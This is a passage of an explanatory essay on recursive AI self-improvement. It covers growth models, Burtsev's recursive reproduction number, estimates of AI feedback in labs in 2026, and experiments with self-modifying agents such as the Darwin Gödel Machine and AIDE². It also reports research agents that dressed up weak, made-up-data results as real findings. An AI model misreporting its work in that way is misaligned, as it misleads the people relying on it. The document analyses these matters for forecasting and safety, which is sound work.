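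He also points out that these models describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but not their intelligence. He regards this as something like a lower limit on what could happen, because an AI workforce could also work on becoming more intelligent, so a low estimate of r is less reassuring than it looks.

### Can a company test for runaway growth?

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn conditions like these into tests that a company could run on its own records. They write I for the capability level. If I always grows at a rate of at least a × I^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than

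T = I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)).

If I starts at 1, a is 0.5 per year and p is 1.5, the limit is four years. I stays finite at every date if its growth rate never exceeds a fixed multiple of I. Mathematicians have long known results of this kind, but the proposal for measuring p is new.

To estimate p, a company would record its capability level over time, plot the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of the level, and measure the slope. A slope clearly above 1 would be evidence of runaway growth. Jafari and colleagues also give a formula for the number of observations needed. Suppose the true slope is 1.1, the measured growth rates scatter by about 30 per cent, and the capability level rises roughly sixfold during the study. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that the slope is above 1, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company would need about 300 independent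 observations, which would take 25 years at one a month.

The slope also depends on the scale's zero point. Jafari and colleagues state that it doesn't, but a simple case contradicts them. If a score grows exponentially, its slope is exactly 1. Adding one point to every reading raises the slope to 2 when the original score is 1, which looks like a runaway. Subtracting a point instead lowers the slope below 1. The scale they recommend sets the level to zero at a chosen reference date, so the choice of date could decide the test's result. The effect fades as the level rises far above the size of the shift, but an early warning would have to work before then.

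Jafari and colleagues' other test uses physical limits. A data centre's power supply limits how many bits its chips can erase per second, and its cables and memory limit how fast data can move. They calculate a ceiling on the rate of improvement by multiplying the tightest of these limits by the largest possible gain in capability per bit. This ceiling rules out infinite growth as long as the benefit a system gets from its hardware increases at most in proportion to its capability.

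But the main dispute is whether that condition holds. In a software explosion, better methods get more and more capability out of the same number of operations. A cap on power would certainly slow research, and companies can measure it accurately, but by itself it can't show that p is at most 1. Jafari and colleagues apply none of their tests to real data, so they leave open how the tests would perform on a company's records.

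### One program or a whole industry

The formula for T gives an upper limit on the time to runaway, but setting a safe running time requires a lower limit. Reversing the inequality in the same algebra provides one. Suppose engineers could prove that a program's capability never grows faster than a × I^p. With the same numbers as before, a of 0.5 per year and p of 1.5, the program would need at least two years to quadruple its capability. A cruder limit would be enough for the half-hour run that the reader proposed in 2012. If each round of self-revision takes at least five minutes on the given computer, the program can complete at most six rounds. If no round can more than double its capability, the program ends the run at most 64 times as capable as it began.

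Engineers can sometimes establish the five-minute figure, but the growth models can't be used to find the limit on the gain per round. An estimate of r averages over a decade of work by thousands of people, so lucky discoveries and dead ends largely cancel out. A single program has no such average, and its progress may come in jumps. Researchers could estimate r from the program's past rounds, but the estimate would apply only to the range the program has already covered.

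The averaging is an advantage when the model is used to forecast progress for a whole industry. Assuming full automation, the model uses a starting pace, a value of r and a minimum delay to predict how long a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take. Before full automation, the forecast also needs the share of the work that people still have to do. If AI does nine tenths of a project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project goes only ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes.

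Because r could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, the model can't yet show whether an automated industry would speed up or slow down. A more precise estimate of r would answer that question, but it still wouldn't show when AI would become dangerous. The model measures progress in doublings of software efficiency, and nobody knows how many doublings separate the first fully automated AI researcher from a system that could take over.

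## Can the start of self-amplifying improvement be detected in advance?

The usual growth models describe an industry in which AI does all of the research. No company had reached that point by late 2026, so an early warning would have to come from companies where people and AI systems still shared the work. Burtsev's recursive reproduction number applies to these companies. When it is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and development is self-amplifying. Companies that could measure the number as it approached 1 might have time to react.

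### How Burtsev builds the number

Burtsev models the pace of progress, or how fast the capability level x rises, as a product of three factors:

pace = b × f(x) × (boost from AI).

The first factor, b, is baseline research productivity, which grows when a company hires people or buys chips. The second, f(x), is the productivity of direct research at level x, which falls as the easy ideas run out. The boost depends on how capable the models were τ ago, where τ is the development-cycle delay.

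Suppose a lucky discovery raises x by 0.01 more than anyone expected. Further discoveries are now harder to find. If the frontier hardening σ is 2, direct research becomes 2 per cent less productive. But the better model can also help more. If the recursive gain a is 3, it could make research 3 per cent more productive in a company where nothing got in the way. With an operational closure χ of 0.5, only half of that gets through, so the boost is 1.5 per cent. That doesn't make up for the 2 per cent loss, and the lead shrinks. The recursive reproduction number is the ratio of the boost to the loss:

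R = χa/σ = 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75.

(R no longer stands for research effort here, as it did in the growth model.)

If the company improves its testing and χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and small leads grow, even though the model and its scores haven't changed. The threshold therefore doesn't correspond to a particular level of capability. A modest model in a well-run company may be above it even when a much stronger model is below it in a company that can't check the output. Hiring people or buying chips doesn't move the threshold either, because doubling b doubles both the boost and the loss.

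### Fast progress below the threshold, slow progress above it

Suppose a company's inputs triple every year, and research at the present pace gets three times as hard every year. The two cancel, so the pace is steady. Then AI starts to help. If we ignore the delay and hold σ and χa constant, Burtsev's equation implies that the pace rises and levels off at 1/(1 − R) times its old value. With R = 0.5 the company then improves twice as fast, and with R = 0.9 ten times as fast. Both values of R are below the threshold, and in both cases the pace would slow if the inputs stopped growing.

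A company just above the threshold can look much less impressive. With R = 1.05 and fixed inputs, its pace of improvement would rise by less than 6 per cent in the first year, too little for any benchmark to detect. If inputs kept tripling, a company with R = 0.95 would be improving 2.7 times as fast after a year, and one with R = 1.05 about 3.3 times as fast. An outsider could hardly tell them apart, although only the first will level off.

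The formula 1/(1 − R) also gave the neutron count in Chicago Pile-1, so a company could try Fermi's method. It would estimate how many times faster it improves because of AI, take the inverse, and extend the line to zero. However, the company has to guess how fast it would be improving without AI, whereas Fermi's group knew what the pile would do without a chain reaction. R can also jump, so a reading below 1 is valid only until the next breakthrough. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as x approaches a limit X set by the current methods, and a breakthrough can suddenly raise X. With his reference values and x at 0.4, moving X from 1 to 1.5 raises R from 0.88 to 1.62.

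### How quickly a lead can grow

Above the threshold, the delay limits how fast a small lead can grow. Let v be the current pace. A lead grows in proportion to e^(λt), where Burtsev's equation gives

λ + vσ = vσR × e^(−λτ).

Rearranging this gives the growth over one cycle:

e^(λτ) = R × vσ/(vσ + λ).

The fraction is below 1 whenever the lead is growing, so the lead can't grow by more than a factor of R in one cycle, and λ can't exceed ln(R)/τ. More chips and staff bring λ closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle raises the limit. At R = 1.2, the lead takes at least 3.8 cycles to double, because 1.2^3.8 ≈ 2. That is about 1.9 years with a six-month cycle and 3.8 months with a one-month cycle.

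The table compares these limits with a new calculation for a company where research gets three times as hard each year.

| R | Fastest doubling, 6-month cycle | Fastest doubling, 1-month cycle | Research 3 times as hard each year, 6-month cycle | Research 3 times as hard each year, 1-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 7.1 years | 14 months | 20 years | 14 years |
| 1.2 | 1.9 years | 3.8 months | 5.2 years | 3.5 years |
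| 2 | 6 months | 1 month | 15 months | 9 months |

A company that discovered its R was slightly above 1 would probably have years to react if R stayed the same. But better models may raise both a and χ, which would quickly shorten that time.

Burtsev's scenarios show how much depends on this. He places today's capability at 0, AGI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit of current methods at 1. He assumes that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, in line with expert surveys, and that the delay is six months. χ starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as models improve. Only *a* differs between the scenarios. The peak values of R are calculated from his formula.

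| Recursive gain a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

These results show that feedback can matter a great deal without ever passing the threshold. With a = 0.5, superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than with no feedback. The results are not forecasts, since no data support any of the values of a.

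### Periods that end, and companies that cross together

In the scenario with a = 3, R starts at 0.75, rises above 1 when x is about 0.11, and falls below 1 again when x is about 0.30, long before AGI. After that, growing difficulty outweighs the feedback. The company keeps its earlier progress, so both later dates still come much sooner than they otherwise would have. Someone who first measured R at x = 0.4 would find it below 1 and might conclude that it had never been higher.

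A period above 1 can also end because AI improves only part of the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a growth spurt. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting the cost of the second step by 90 per cent lowers the total by 45 per cent. Making it free lowers the total by half, and then the spurt ends unless AI starts to help with the first step. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and least with designing new architectures.

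A group of companies can also cross the threshold together, even if none of them would alone. Suppose that each point gained at company A leads to 0.7 points at A in the next cycle and 0.4 points at its rival B, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Each point gained at B likewise leads to 0.7 points at B and 0.4 at A. Neither company is self-amplifying on its own, because each point leads to only 0.7 more. But if both gain one point, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 points in the next cycle, so the pair is self-amplifying. For larger or less symmetrical groups, Burtsev puts these effects in a matrix and uses its largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which a gain grows each cycle when it is divided among the companies in the right proportions.

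In one of his invented scenarios, three companies that exchange ideas freely get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, despite spending 20 per cent less effort than the reference case. Closed laboratories with normal effort take 6.1 years, and rival blocs with 20 per cent more effort take about 4.5. A regulator who tested each of the three companies separately would find nothing wrong.

### A rough estimate for 2026

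Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, derived nearly the same threshold independently. They ask when AI progress would accelerate with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

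The first term is r in the growth models. Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given capability, as measured by Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments had all roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they use the finding that a 1 per cent increase in training compute goes with about 0.065 more ECI points, and assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The loop then closes if each ECI point raises research effort by about 15 per cent. That extra effort would make algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient than they would otherwise have been, which would add about one more ECI point.

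The middle term is the hardest to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence for it, but they make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. They conclude that feedback was "not currently strong enough", though it seemed to be getting stronger. In Burtsev's terms, R was about 0.6.

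The true value could be lower for several reasons. Engineers reported the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Engineers' work is also only one input to research, alongside chips for experiments. And better algorithms may help only in larger models, in which case progress would stall without more training compute, however good the research.

Other weaknesses could mean that the calculation understates the feedback. The survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. More seriously, the 9 per cent return is an average. If the whole gain came during the last 8 points, the return over those points was 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The calculation also leaves out the money loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.

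The result also depends on the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, which researchers dispute. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold, although these don't all cover the same parts of training. With everything else unchanged, R would be about 0.2 at 1.5-fold growth, but 10-fold growth would raise it to about 1.2 and reverse the conclusion. The calculation therefore can't rule out that the threshold had already been passed, but it does show which measurements would settle the question.

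### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more confident. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues to estimate that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong. In Burtsev's terms, his estimate puts R between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the 0.6 that follows from the engineers' survey.

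A second method in Cunningham and colleagues' paper can produce the same range. It treats AI systems as extra researchers, whose contribution depends on how many of them run and how good they are. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the response of research effort to capability equals γ × S. S is the share of the budget that goes on running AI, and γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older data suggest that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. Suppose S is a tenth. Multiplying by 6.5, the number of ECI points that each unit of log efficiency brings, gives

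R = 0.15 × 0.1 × 6.5 ≈ 0.1, or 0.3 × 0.1 × 6.5 ≈ 0.2.

The loop would then need to be 5 to 10 times stronger. With γ = 0.3, the loop would pass the threshold once just over half of the research budget went to running AI, but with γ = 0.15 it would never pass the threshold.

No company has published S, and it may be changing very fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Because R is proportional to S in this method, an estimate of R could be badly out of date within half a year.

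Naam's follow-up article, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, offers evidence that the loop loses strength along the way. It reports that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. At that rate, doubling the tokens yields roughly 7 per cent more experiments. This is useful evidence that χ is low, but experiments need chips as well as ideas, and counting them doesn't show whether they got better.

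He also disputes the assumption, in a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. In the experiments he reviews, the gains from adding AI agents fall sharply on hard problems as teams grow. If each doubling of the number of agents adds only a fixed amount of progress, adding agents can't keep up with research that gets harder by a fixed percentage. He grants that better models, rather than more copies, might keep up, and that there is little data on large teams.

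METR's *Notes* include a higher estimate by Thomas Kwa, based on Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. If productivity doubled over the same 16 points, R would be about 0.3, and the loop would need to be 3.6 times stronger. The gain probably built up over more than 16 points, which would lower R.

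Other replies to Naam concern the future more than the arithmetic. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that one solved a famous open problem in 2026. He thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics for the same to happen there. If so, averages over the past two years are little help in predicting the next model. But a computer can often check a proof cheaply, while a new training method may need an expensive experiment. In the same article, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with Naam. They find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, which in Burtsev's terms means σ is high.

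Noah Smith, who published Naam's essays, doubts that the threshold matters much, because he thinks AI is on course to surpass people either way. That is a good reason not to treat an R below 1 as proof of safety, but the threshold still affects how much time people would have to respond.

### What can companies measure?

The delay is the easiest quantity to measure because companies know when they finish and release their models, but the delay varies with the kind of improvement. Burtsev's figure of six months is only a plausible choice.

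Baseline productivity is also feasible to measure. Companies know what they spend on staff and chips, though outsiders see only parts of it. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. They also ask for the training compute of models since 2024, because nobody can estimate recent algorithmic efficiency well without it.

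Frontier hardening is more difficult to measure. The estimates of r compare progress with the growth in inputs, but this comparison no longer isolates frontier hardening because AI's own contribution hides part of the difficulty. A new method may also have changed the hardening itself. The best estimates of σ therefore describe the years before 2025.

The feedback itself is the least well estimated. Burtsev says that no direct evidence establishes a or how χ changes as models improve. A company would need only their product to calculate R, not the separate values. It could give its newest model to randomly chosen teams, leave the others with an older one, and compare their progress. Suppose the models are 5 ECI points apart, output varies between teams by about 50 per cent, and the true R is 1.2. With Cunningham and colleagues' other values, the company would need about 165 teams in each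 group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that R is above 1. Few companies have that many comparable teams, and any that did would be reluctant to withhold their best model from half of them.

It is also unclear how readily AI labour can replace chips, which controls how fast χ falls as a company adds AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from the same data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap substitute for an experiment, which is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. Nobody has published figures on how much of one company's gain reaches another, so the number for the whole industry is unknown.

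### Does newer evidence change the inputs?

In November 2026, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Assuming that AI caused all of the speed-up and that the assumptions behind the formula 1/(1 − R) hold, R is about 0.5 if the pace has levelled off, or about 0.7 if the AI help began suddenly a year earlier and the pace is still rising. Both values are close to Cunningham and colleagues' 0.6 and far above Naam's range. But METR thinks AI caused only about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The same average could also have come from a process that started slowly and whose R has since passed 1.

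The delay between a gain and its return may need revising too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, much faster than one every six months. The delay could still be longer than the gap between models, because companies can prepare several at once.

Staff using the best of these models told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. With Cunningham and colleagues' other values, a doubling of research effort puts R above 1 if the two models are less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. That would be the first direct sign of R crossing 1, but the productivity figures come from informal polls, and research effort probably grew less than reported productivity did. METR's scores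 also come from Anthropic's own version of the index, so the gap between the models doesn't translate directly into ECI points.

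## What can small self-improving systems teach?

Small self-improving systems are easier to experiment on than whole companies, because researchers can restart them from the same point, change one thing and compare the results. Several groups have built such systems since 2023. Most rewrite their own scaffold but leave the language model unchanged.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues described the Self-Taught Optimizer, which uses a language model to improve programs, and applied it to its own code. They scored each new version by how well it improved other programs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues object that being good at such tasks doesn't always mean being good at self-improvement. They built a coding agent instead, because rewriting its own code is a coding task.

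The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes itself only after finding a proof that the change is useful. The Darwin version relies on test results instead. In each round it picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score has fallen. The language model and the procedure for choosing parents stay fixed throughout.

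Later systems relax some of these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of a version's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

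*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a self-improving system for AI research. An inner agent works on tasks such as training a small model. An outer agent reads the scores of earlier inner agents and rewrites the code of the best one. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher on test data that the inner agent never sees. Every version gets the same amount of money to spend, so a higher score reflects a better method rather than more computing power.

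*RSI-Env* (2026) lets an agent retrain its model. In one case, the agent first improved its scaffold. The improved agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them.

| System | What it could change | Test | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | its own code | repairing real software | 20% | 50% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, separate run | its own code | programming exercises in several languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |
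| AIDE² | the inner agent's code | average score on AI research tasks | 0.703 | 0.778 |
| RSI-Env agent | its own code, then its model | short factual questions | 82% | 88% |

Scores measured during a run overstate some of these gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine rose to 38 per cent on the 50 programming exercises that guided its search, but reached only 30.7 per cent on the full set. A drop like this is normal when the best of 80 versions is chosen using a small test, because the top score is usually partly luck.

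Many of the changes were also fairly mundane. The original agent could only view or replace whole files, while later versions could edit single lines. Later versions could also make several attempts and have a model choose the best. These changes also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19 per cent in the original scaffold and 59.5 per cent in the improved one. Its predecessor had scored 20 per cent in the original scaffold, so the crude tools were probably preventing the newer model from using much of its ability, and gains from removing such obstacles stop once the obstacles are gone.

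None of the runs reached a clear limit, though they were all short. The Darwin Gödel Machine stopped after 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on the software-repair test, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have kept improving. AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days. Seven beat the best version so far, five of them in the first half of the run. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat one that engineers at Weco AI, the company behind the experiment, had developed over two years. One of these benchmarks covered weather forecasting, a subject that wasn't in the tasks used to select rewrites. But the version from rewrite 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so the later gains didn't carry over to every benchmark.

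### Does a better agent make better improvements?

In the main AIDE² run, Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting and used a stronger model than the inner agents. The inner agent improved but never took over the job of improving agents, so the result provides little evidence about feedback strength.

Srikanth and colleagues also tried one of the improved agents in the outer role. It kept finding improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at this than the human-built agent, and more runs would have cost too much. Their three complete runs of the original set-up produced seven, two and four accepted improvements. If that spread is typical, researchers would need about 130 runs with each agent for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent increase in the number of improvements found, and about six with each to detect a doubling.

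The Darwin Gödel Machine provides better evidence of feedback. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every change, however good its successors had become. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. Better coding agents apparently made better changes, but the comparison doesn't show whether the recursive reproduction number was above 1.

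The RSI-Env agent gained three points in each of its two steps. Two steps are too few to show a trend, and they aren't strictly comparable because one changed the code and the other changed the model. *RSI-Env* also reports that gains on one test could come with losses on others, and that stronger outside improvers didn't consistently get better results. If these findings hold generally, the feedback from self-improvement is weaker than the models' capabilities would suggest.

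### Speeding up the code that trains AI

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar evolutionary search to improve programs other than itself. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one calculation used to train Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut their training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

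AlphaEvolve made the calculation 23 per cent faster but cut training time by only 1 per cent, which suggests that the calculation took up about 5 per cent of training time. Even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about that much. Savings of this size are worth a lot of money to Google, but they do little to speed up the next round of research.

Anthropic's results look far more dramatic. The company asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. According to its essay *When AI builds itself*, the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, doubling every 2.7 months.

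The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's training code, while a test needs code with plenty of room for improvement. The same model could speed up the test code enormously but a company's best code only slightly. Anthropic's task also isn't a self-improvement loop, because models don't start from the faster code written by earlier ones. It measures how much models have improved at one kind of engineering, but not how much AI contributed to that improvement.

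### Models that learn from their own answers

A model can also generate its own training data, but only if something separates good answers from bad ones. Suppose that a model answers a set of questions and then judges its own answers. It keeps a fraction a of the right answers and a fraction b of the wrong ones, and trains on what it kept. If it then answers like the sample it trained on,

odds of a right answer after training = (a/b) × odds before.

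Suppose the model starts with half its answers right, and keeps 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The ratio a/b is 3, so the odds of a right answer triple each round, from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1 and then 27:1. The share of right answers rises from 50 per cent to 75, 90 and then 96 per cent.

In practice the ratio is unlikely to stay at 3. Training removes the mistakes that the model can detect, so more and more of those that remain are ones it accepts as correct. Once it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, a/b is 1, and further training of this kind doesn't improve the model, however many answers it writes. If it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, perhaps because they sound more confident, the ratio falls below 1 and training makes the model worse. The model improves only while it is better at judging answers than at writing them, a difference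 that researchers call the generation-verification gap.

An outside checker can keep the gap open. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof, which keeps b close to zero. This is why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works so well in mathematics and coding. But the model still learns nothing from a problem it never solves, and many research decisions have no such checker. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists, as one of the open questions for researchers, under what conditions repeated training on model output degenerates.

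### Agents with a real research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that no automatic checker can score. The experiment, which Salvaggio cites, took its questions from two unpublished NeurIPS papers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing credit and web access to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

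The reviewers gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, then presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and both finished early with more than half of their model budget unspent.

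The agents' use of feedback complicates the account of self-training, because it shows that a system can judge work well and still fail to act on that judgement. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that human reviewers found later, so the AI was better at judging research than at producing it. But the agents added caveats when they should have redesigned the study.

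Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail on both papers one time in four, so the result rules out only a high success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the original scaffold is less likely to be the cause. Both models now have successors. The logs of how the agents failed are more useful than the count of two rejections, because a later test can check whether newer models still fail in the same ways.

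*ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, found a similar limit on the benefits of extra time. The agents made most of their gains early and typically levelled off after about nine hours. They then spent much of their additional computing power on debugging and repeating similar experiments.

### The experiments that Epoch proposed

In November 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that more analysis of old data would achieve little. They had tried to estimate the returns to research from the number of published papers in each field, but ideas move between fields, so a field's paper count misses some of the research behind its progress. For example, language models use a kind of connection between layers that drew heavily on computer vision research. Company records have a similar gap because they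 leave out academic research.

Ho and Whitfill also doubt the standard growth model. Economists designed it for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply the AI workforce many times over in a few years. The model implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress almost at once, but experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

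They propose several experiments:

- Give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how much they innovate, which would show how far chips limit progress.
- Train models of different sizes with the same new methods to see whether what works in small models also works in large ones.
- Vary the training data and the algorithms separately to find out how much of past progress came from better data.

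The answers could greatly change the forecast. Ho and Whitfill's figures, based on OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, imply returns to research of about 1. If computing power stops growing and labour can only partly replace it, their method gives about a third.

Cost is the main obstacle. Testing whether a method works at the largest scale requires enough chips for a training run of that size, and only a few companies have them. One reader of the essay suggested that it would be better to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data.

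Nobody seems to have published the full trial, which would vary labour and computing power separately. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill, were still working from existing data and asking AI companies to share more. Epoch's list of its own work on the subject, *AI software progress*, doesn't include the experiments either.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) kept computing power the same and changed the researcher. On each of eight tasks, a model or a human expert had 40 hours on a single chip and chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder did all the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing power than the best human expert on each task to reach the same score, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37.

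This efficiency advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the models' final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. The two rates can differ because progress slows towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, while a model is always 0.1 ahead. The model reaches 1.0 in half the time, so it counts as twice as efficient, though its score is only about 10 per cent higher. Someone who forecasts self-improvement from the three-month figure needs to explain why the time saved will lead to better final results. The tasks also had quick feedback and easily checked answers, unlike the questions in the shadow evaluations.

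### What carries over from small to large?

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho discusses a small version of the experiment on model size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 operations, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

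A researcher who had tested only the smallest size would have badly underestimated the transformer. But the large figure is also uncertain, because it extends the trend five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. A straight line through the two measured values on logarithmic axes gives about 14,000 at 10^23 operations. A slope one sixth lower would give about 5,000.

Other methods fail when models grow. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Conversely, training a model to reason at length probably would not have helped one as small as GPT-2, but it became very important in later models. A small self-improving system that judges every change by a small test could therefore keep changes that don't work in larger systems and discard the ones that matter most in them.

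Scaling laws are the field's best example of successful prediction from small to large. They describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as computing power C increases:

loss = L₀ + k × C^(−b).

Researchers fit L₀, k and b to small models and extend the curve. OpenAI used this method to make predictions about GPT-4 from much smaller models.

Particular abilities are harder to predict. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model has to get every one right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the task about 1 per cent of the time. That rises to 12 per cent if it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and to 82 per cent at 99 per cent. Steady improvement at each step therefore looks like a sudden jump in the success rate for the whole task. A smooth loss curve also doesn't show how reliable a model will be at each step of a particular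 task.

*AIRA_2* (2026) offers something closer to a scaling law for research agents. It fits a formula for the score that N agents achieve in t hours:

score = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1).

The best way to use twice the computing power is to run about 1.4 times as many agents for about 1.4 times as long. Because the formula uses logarithms, returns diminish as computing power grows. The formula closely matches the observed scores, but its constants came from fitting such scores. It also describes using more computing power on one task, whereas a self-improving system changes the agent between tasks.

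For self-improvement, the most useful quantity to predict would be the ratio of the gains produced by a new version of an agent to those produced by the version before it. Researchers would give both versions the same code to improve and the same budget. If the older version raised the score by 10 points and the newer one by 8, the ratio would be 0.8. Researchers could measure this ratio in several small systems, then publish the range they expected for a larger one before running it, along with the point at which they expected gains to stop. If they predicted between 0.6 and 0.9 and measured 1.2, they would know that their theory was wrong. Several correct predictions, each for a larger system than the last, would be a reason to trust the next one.

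## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Researchers can't rerun a company's history without AI, so to estimate how much AI speeds up its research, they have to compare its current pace with its past pace. METR made this comparison at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and described its access to internal data as unprecedented.

### The change of pace at Anthropic

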